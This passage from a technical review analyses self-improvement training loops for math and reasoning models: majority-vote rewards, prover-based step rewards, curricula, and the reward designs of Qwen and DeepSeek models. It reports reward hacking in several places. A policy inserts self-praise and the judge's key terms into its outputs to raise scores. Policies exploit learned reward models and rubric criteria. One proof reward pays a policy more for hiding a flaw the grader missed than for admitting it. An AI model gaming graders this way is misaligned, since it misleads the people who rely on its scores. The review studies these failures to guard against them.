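For majority-vote rewards, He and colleagues calculate how fast sharpening should happen. Let *p* be the total probability of all solutions that reach the favoured answer. Those solutions earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. Putting these rewards into the formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives:

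*p*′ = *p* e^(1/β) / [*p* e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*]

Dividing by 1 − *p*′ shows that the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grow by a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 1, each fully optimised update multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The table shows an example for one problem with invented starting probabilities.

| Updates | Favoured answer | Second answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
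| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Accuracy rises from 40 to 93 percent if the favoured answer is right, but falls from 35 to 4 percent if the second answer is right.

According to He and colleagues' theorem, the favoured answer's share approaches 1 geometrically, with the remainder multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each update (0.37 at β = 1). The stated assumptions are that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises with every update, but these don't guarantee that the share approaches 1. For example, a share that goes from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, with each rise half the last, keeps increasing but never passes 0.5.

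The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the optimum. Near the end, the remainder then shrinks by a factor of 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)) per update. The stated rate holds only if η = 1, which means the model is fully optimised before every new vote. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor at β = 1 is 0.94, and halving the remainder takes about 11 updates.

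The result also depends on measuring the KL penalty from the current policy each time. If the penalty were always measured from the original model and the vote did not change, the optimum would stay at 0.64 however long training ran. But a fixed reference offers little protection when β is as small as in *MATH-SHEPHERD*.

The majority stayed stable, as the theorem assumes, when the team trained on single problems with 1,024 attempts each. Real training uses far fewer attempts, so chance can reverse a narrow lead. It also mixes many problems in each batch, and updates from one problem can change the vote on another. Wilson and colleagues saw some wrong majorities become correct in this way. The theorem therefore describes training on a single problem well, but is only a rough guide to a whole training run.

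### Whose success rates should define progress

When an answer key is available, a loop can also reward each step for the change it makes in the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues compare measuring that chance with the policy's own rollouts and with those of another model, the prover. In their method, a step's effective reward is:

*Q*_policy + α *A*_prover

*Q*_policy is the policy's chance of success after the step. *A*_prover is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success, and α is the weight given to that change.

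If the policy is its own prover, *A* equals *Q*_policy minus the policy's chance of success before the step. That earlier chance is the same for every candidate next step, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. This leaves (1 + α)*Q*_policy, which pushes the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward, but more strongly. Values estimated from the policy's own rollouts can therefore help only by reducing noise. PRIME's reward model started as a copy of the policy and still improved training, but this doesn't contradict the theory because its scores were learned estimates.

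A useful prover can still be closely related to the policy. For example, it can be the policy given *K* attempts from each point, with success counted if any attempt is right. If the policy succeeds with probability *q* on each attempt, this best-of-*K* prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. The table shows how using this prover changes the difference in success probability between two candidate steps.

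| Policy's chances after the two steps | Difference | Best-of-4 difference | Best-of-32 difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | almost 0 |

Extra attempts make the better step easier to identify when the policy usually fails, but harder to identify when it often succeeds. The information still comes from the answer key, and the extra computation makes it easier to use.

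Setlur and colleagues prove that the improvement from one small update is at least proportional to:

Var(*A*_prover) + E[*A*_prover × *A*_policy]

Both terms are taken over the steps that the policy might write next. The first is large when the prover clearly separates good steps from bad ones. The second is negative when steps that are good for one model tend to be bad for the other. (The last two lines of the printed proof have a minus sign before the second term, but the line they follow from has a plus.) A prover weaker than the policy can still help, as long as its success varies enough between steps.

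The search experiments fit this account. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model searched for solutions step by step, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself. After training with a prover's rewards, the 2-billion-parameter policy also solved some problems that its supervised version had failed to solve in 256 attempts, so the extra signal seems to have extended the range of problems it could solve by sampling.

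The theorem assumes that success rates are known exactly and that the probability of each step after each possible partial solution can be adjusted separately. Real training loops use a reward model's estimates, and one update changes the policy's behaviour on many problems at once. The signal from a high-variance prover could then be mostly noise.

### Whether step labels are needed at all

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether learning requires much less data with step rewards than with outcome rewards. They assume that each solution's total reward is the sum of hidden step rewards. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then uses them as if someone had labelled every step.

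Learning is difficult because the policy being trained behaves differently from the one that produced the data. Consider a game of ten moves, left or right, in which many routes lead to the same position. The data come from random play, and the new policy always goes left. At each step, the new policy goes left twice as often as random play, but it takes the complete all-left route 2^10, or 1,024, times as often. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from outcomes might depend on this much larger ratio.

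Jia and colleagues prove that a limit on how often the new policy visits each position and move, compared with the data, is enough. With *n* solutions of *H* steps each, the error in a policy's estimated reward is at most about:

*H*^(3/2) √(*C*_step / *n*)

*C*_step is the largest such ratio at any single step, and the formula omits a logarithmic term. Doubling the number of steps may require eight times as much data, but the requirement no longer grows exponentially with length.

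Errors in the step rewards could cancel, for example if one step is 0.3 too high and the next is 0.3 too low. But when many routes pass through the same position, the error on each route into it has to cancel the error on every route out. That is possible only if the errors on the routes in are all nearly equal, a condition that few combinations of errors meet.

Language models don't meet this condition. Their "position" is usually the whole text so far, so solutions that differ even slightly, such as "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" and "2 × 4 = 8 dozen", never reach the same position again. The ratio for a single step is then as large as the ratio for a complete solution, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in discussing training on preferences. The theorem therefore doesn't show that step labels are unnecessary for written reasoning. It also defines a step's value as its contribution to the final reward,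 which doesn't measure whether the working is sound.

A second theorem shows that if training maximises the total change in the prover's chance of success, the best policy is the same as under the outcome reward, whichever fixed model is the prover, because the changes telescope. Setlur and colleagues instead study how quickly a policy improves, and they credit each step only with its own change. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over exactly to their method.

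The theorem also allows for errors in the estimated step values. The effect of these errors grows with the number of steps and with how often the policy reaches solutions that were rare in the reward model's training data. A small average error can therefore cause a large loss when the policy moves towards unfamiliar text, as happens in over-optimisation.

### Growth, saturation and the order of problems

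Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, model a simpler loop. In each round, the policy answers *n* questions, a checker keeps the correct answers and the policy fine-tunes on them. A better policy gets more answers accepted, so it has more data for the next round.

If the current accuracy is *V_t*, about *nV_t* answers pass. The error from training on limited data shrinks with the square root of that number. Leaving out a small correction for chance, their guarantee for the next round is:

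*V*_(t+1) ≥ 1 − γ − *k*/√*V_t*

Here *k* is proportional to 1/√*n*, and γ is the largest share of questions that the policy may solve much less often than its average.

With invented values of γ = 0 and *k* = 0.3, a policy that starts at 20 percent is guaranteed at least 33 percent after one round. Over the next four rounds, the guarantee rises to 48, 57, 60 and 61 percent, and it levels off at 62 percent. If the policy starts below 11 percent, too few answers pass and the guarantee falls. Quadrupling the number of questions halves *k*, and the range in which the guarantee rises widens from 11–62 percent to 2–84 percent.

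These figures are guaranteed minimums, so a fall in them doesn't prove that accuracy will fall. But Liu and colleagues' experiments broadly followed the predicted pattern. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on an easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated problems, before and after three rounds.

| Model | GSM8K | Change | DeepMind Mathematics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
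| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 → 2.7 | −0.3 | 18.9 → 36.1 | +17.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1 → 5.6 | −0.5 | 37.0 → 54.4 | +17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4 → 13.6 | +3.2 | 55.9 → 70.4 | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 → 20.2 | +2.1 | 74.0 → 83.0 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 → 30.7 | +3.2 | 85.1 → 92.8 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 → 43.8 | +5.2 | 97.9 → 96.7 | −1.2 |

The two weakest models lost accuracy on GSM8K, and the strongest lost accuracy on problems it could nearly always solve. These models' GSM8K scores are very low, perhaps because the set-up left little room for written reasoning, so the direction of change is more informative than the level. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 27.5 to 23.5 percent with 600 questions per round but rose to 30.7 percent with 2,400. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question raised the final score to 32.9 percent.

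In theory, a model can also gain more by starting with easy questions, because they produce many accepted answers and so strengthen the policy before it reaches harder ones. Liu and colleagues prove that this order gives a better guarantee than mixing all difficulties in every round, provided that there are enough questions, the starting policy is good enough and the difficulty levels are moderately far apart. The order hardly matters when the levels are too similar, and when they are too far apart the policy gets too few correct answers at the next level.

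They tested this with Qwen3-8B on ten kinds of DeepMind problem, after excluding kinds on which the order made little difference. A strict sequence of easy, medium and hard beat the constant mixture on six of the ten. A partial ordering, which kept some questions of every level in each round, did better on nine, though several of those gains were within the margin of error. The best ordering raised the score by 17 points on one type of addition and subtraction problem, but the strict sequence lowered it by 6.6 points on finding the nearest whole-number root.

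The guarantee requires the policy to have a reasonable chance on nearly all questions. But Agrawal and colleagues' small Qwen2.5 policy failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of MATH problems. If γ were that high, the guarantee could never exceed 54.4 percent, however many questions the team used.

The theory also relies on an outside checker that accepts only correct answers. When a learned reward model does the checking, the policy can get more answers accepted by improving or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In the majority-vote runs that collapsed, nearly every attempt earned the full reward while accuracy fell.

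## What developers report from their own systems

Developers of large models rarely have a perfect checker, so they use rewards they can compute. Some have published what they used and what they gave up. Their reports cover training runs that few academic groups could afford. But developers usually change many things at once, seldom run the comparisons that would isolate the effect of each change, and choose which failures to mention.

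### One reward model with three uses

In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (September 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team described a family of mathematics models built with what they called self-improvement at every stage. They trained one reward model and used it to select fine-tuning data, guide reinforcement learning and rerank answers.

The team trained the reward model on 618,000 problems in English and Chinese, each with six solutions from the family's own models. They marked solutions right or wrong using an answer key and trained the reward model to score right solutions above wrong ones. Because the labels recorded only final answers and each solution got a single score, this was an outcome reward model, although the team describes it as giving feedback on intermediate steps.

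The team built the fine-tuning data by having its best model so far write many solutions to each problem. When the answer was known, the team kept the solutions that reached it. Synthetic problems had no reliable answer, so the team relied on the models' own outputs instead. It chose the most likely answer by weighted majority vote and kept the highest-scoring solutions that agreed with it.

In reinforcement learning, the reward combined the answer key with the reward model:

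reward = σ(0.5*m*) + *v* − 1

Here *m* is the reward model's score, and *v* is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, right solutions get a reward between 0 and 1 and wrong ones get a reward between −1 and 0. A right solution with a score of −4 gets 0.12, while a wrong one with a score of 4 gets −0.12. The policy therefore can't exploit the reward model to get a higher reward for a wrong answer than for a right one, as it could when Gao and colleagues added up raw step scores.

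The choice of problems gave further protection, because it meant the policy rarely learned from the reward model's ranking of wrong answers alone. The team kept 66,000 problems that its models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, then sampled 32 solutions to each during training. A policy that solves a problem a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting all 32 wrong, so early in training nearly every group of solutions contained both right and wrong ones.

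Only the gain from reranking can be separated from the rest. The table gives average accuracy on seven English tests, without tools.

| Policy | Single answer | Majority vote of 8 | Reward model's choice of 8 | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 | +3.9 |
| 7B | 63.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 | +2.7 |
| 72B | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 | +0.6 |

(For the 7B model's single answers, the report gives an average of 62.9, but the seven individual scores average 63.3.)

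The same 72-billion-parameter reward model scored all three policies, and it was much larger than two of them. The 72B policy, which comes closest to a model scoring its own work, gained the least. On a multiple-choice science test, answers chosen by the reward model were right 80.1 percent of the time, compared with 84.9 percent for answers chosen by vote, and were slightly less accurate than a single answer. Reranking helped more on hard contest problems when the policy could run Python. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, choosing among 64 solutions with the reward model instead of a vote raised the number solved from 13 to 21 for the 7B policy and from 14 to 18 for the 72B policy.

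The other two uses have no separate figures. The 7B model's score on MATH rose from 55.4 percent before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 83.6 percent after both, but the test prompts differed, and fine-tuning on correct solutions would have helped even without a reward model to select them. An earlier 72B model had also written part of the text used to pretrain the whole family, so part of the smaller models' improvement is better described as distillation from a larger model.

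Yang and colleagues were more careful than many about the final test, and removed MATH training problems that were almost copies of test problems. One of these asked for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, while the test problem used 9.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 went back to checking answers

The Qwen team later found that step labels from rollouts were poor data for training models to locate errors. DeepSeek had also used step scores, in the two-round training of *DeepSeekMath*, but changed its approach for its next reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned only from automatic checks. These compared mathematical answers with a key, ran code against test cases and checked the format of the output. Single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and taking a vote among 16 answers raised it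 to 86.7 percent.

The team had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. A line break works for short solutions, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of 2024 contest problems, often doubting itself and starting again. It isn't obvious whether an attempt that the model later abandons should count as a bad step.
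- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. The team thought that automatic labels might not be good enough and that human labelling would not scale.
- The policy will end up exploiting a learned reward. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes extra computation and complicates the whole process.

The developers accepted that process reward models are good at reranking answers and can help guide a search. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, they found the benefit small relative to the added computation.

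These reasons are plausible, but *DeepSeek-R1* offers no measurements to support them. It gives no accuracy figures for the abandoned runs and no details of the process reward model or its labels. It itemises the 147,000 GPU-hours used for the successful training but does not report the compute used for the failed attempt.

DeepSeek also doesn't say whether the failed attempts came before or after R1-Zero, a gap noted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research ideas developed. The order matters because the project's first reinforcement learning runs, on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. If the team tested step scores only on models like these, the failure may have had little to do with step scores.

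The DeepSeek team supports its claim that exploitation of reward models is inevitable by citing OpenAI's over-optimisation study, which used neither step scores nor mathematics. In the team's own example, a policy was trained against a reward model for helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This reward model had learned from 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3. The team still used it for general questions, which have no answer key, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, which limited how long the policy could exploit it.

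DeepSeek also abandoned a loop much like rStar-Math's. A value model guided a tree search for answers, the policy and the value model both trained on the results, and the process repeated. The number of possible continuations was far larger than in chess, and capping the search left the policy stuck with mediocre solutions. The value model was hard to train well, which made it hard to improve from round to round. rStar-Math improved over four rounds, but it used code checks and pairwise training. DeepSeek's account is too brief to show whether either would have made its loop work.

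The DeepSeek team cautions that its failures with these methods don't prove they can't work. PRIME soon succeeded on a smaller scale, where training with step scores gave better results than training with the answer key alone. But reranking could add little to a finished model as strong as DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024. A majority vote solved 86.7 percent of the problems, and at least one of 64 answers was right on 90.0 percent, so even a perfect reranker would have solved only one more of the 30 problems.

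### A grader for proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws when asked to check them. DeepSeek therefore returned to learned rewards in November 2025, ten months after the R1 report.

The team collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a language model as a grader, which wrote a review of each proof ending in a score. The grader received a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the expert's score and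 *s*′ was the grader's.

This reward depended only on the score, so the grader could earn it by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it justified the score with an error that wasn't in the proof. To prevent this, experts rated a set of the grader's reviews, and the team trained a second grader on these ratings. This *meta-verifier* judges whether the faults named in a review exist and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating and trained the first grader again.

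The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier both supplied the training reward and measured the quality of the reviews, so some of the rise could come from reviews it overrates. Only new expert ratings could rule that out.

### Training the policy to agree with the grader

When the policy wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained it on both tasks together. After each proof, the policy reviews its own work and gives it a score *s*′. If *s* is now the grader's score for the proof and *q* is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-review, the reward for a correctly formatted response is:

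*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*q*

The table applies this formula to five cases, assuming that the meta-verifier gives every self-review full marks.

| Proof | Grader's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the grader notices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the grader notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
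| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The policy gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw that the grader has noticed than for denying it, which gives it a reason to look for errors and fix them before finishing. But the last two rows show that if the grader has missed a flaw, the policy gets a higher reward for calling the proof perfect than for pointing the flaw out. The training therefore rewards agreement with the grader, and it rewards honesty only when the grader is right.

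### How extra grading replaced human labels

Each iteration trained the grader first and then started the policy from it. The next grader started from a model that combined both skills. As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. The team first sped up the work by showing experts several of the grader's reviews of each proof, then automated the labelling:

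1. The grader writes *n* independent reviews of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each review that reports a fault *m* times, and the review counts as valid if most assessments confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the reviews with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no review finds a valid fault, it gets 1. Otherwise, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that each review has a 10 percent chance of finding a certain flaw. With *n* = 64 and *k* = 2, at least two reviews will find it 99 percent of the time. But if each review of a sound proof has a 5 percent chance of reporting a fault that isn't there, at least two of the 64 will do so for 84 percent of sound proofs, which will then be judged flawed. A meta-verifier that wrongly confirms only one in 20 of these false reports cuts that rate to about 1 percent.

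Proof labels get stricter as reviews are added, unlike hard step labels, which get more lenient with more rollouts. Training the grader on these proof labels can teach it to find in one review what previously took dozens. Theory allows this kind of gain without new outside information.

The calculation assumes that reviews fail independently. If the grader never detects a certain kind of flaw, all 64 reviews will miss it. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next grader learns to accept the same mistake.

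Automatic labels completely replaced human ones in the last two iterations. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but give no agreement rate.

### Choosing which proof to submit

For the hardest problems, the finished model both wrote the proofs and graded them. It first wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. In every round, the search kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and selected eight reviews of each, preferring reviews that reported faults. The model wrote a separate revision of the proof for each selected review. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. If every revision also received 64 reviews, one problem could require about 8,000 proofs and half a million reviews.

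A search this large could easily find flawed proofs that fool the grader. A flawed proof has a 53 percent chance of passing all 64 reviews if each review has a 1 percent chance of spotting the flaw. It is therefore important that people also mark the selected proofs, as DeepSeek's experts did for three contests.

| Contest | Problems | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
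| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 12 | 11 | 98.3% |

The first two results were at gold-medal level. The Putnam result was 118 points out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

Every proof that the experts judged fully correct had passed all 64 reviews. On the unsolved problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the model hadn't simply learned to exploit the grader, although it covers only 24 problems and the experts worked for the developer.

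Other comparisons in the report are less independent. The model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but the scores came from the grader used in its training. The same grader measured how much proofs improved over repeated revisions.

The reported results don't show how much of the success came from the training loop and how much from the experts, the strong starting model and the search. Experts scored the first proofs, rated the first reviews and helped with labelling until the last two iterations. The report doesn't give the number of items they marked or the total number of iterations. The contest results also don't include a version of the model trained without the meta-verifier, the self-reviews or the automatic labels.

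Proofs written in a formal language don't need a learned grader. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, also solved five of the six Olympiad problems from 2025. Lean checks every line mechanically, so a policy gains nothing from a proof that only looks convincing.

### Outputs that praise themselves

Many tasks have neither an answer key nor a formal language. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained models to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, such as what a terminal would display after a command. A good prediction needn't match the real output exactly, since details like the time can differ, so a language model scored each prediction on five qualities, for a total of 5 to 25 points. Code could also check some predictions, and gave each of these either 0 or 25 points.

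The policy learned to include praise for itself in its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

The team made three fixes. It used the code checks as an anchor, since praise can't influence them. It told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output could be right, so praise there earned no reward. It also showed the judge only the predicted output, not the policy's reasoning.

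The team combined the judge's scores and the code checks in a ratio of 9 to 1, so the code checks had fairly little influence on the reward. If this means a weighted sum, passing the code check adds 2.5 points to the reward, while getting three extra points from the judge adds 2.7. The model could then still gain more from self-praise than from a correct prediction, so the other two repairs were probably needed as well. In Qwen2.5-Math, by contrast, no score from the reward model could outweigh the answer check.

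The team also tried simpler rewards. For one, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely improved the policy, because the judge chose arbitrarily when the prediction was nearly identical to the real output. For another, a judge decided whether the new prediction or one from the original policy was closer to the truth. This worked, but slowly, because the judge was inconsistent when both predictions were plausible.

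A more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader trained on the median scores of several frontier models, which reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes but brings in outside judgement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies trained with a stronger grader and a written list of criteria. Judges who used the list preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the original model. The policy had improved mainly on criteria that reward including something, such as completeness, and the list didn't cover other important failings. Learned graders may suit proofs better than most open-ended tasks, because requiring every step to be justified is already close to what mathematicians want.
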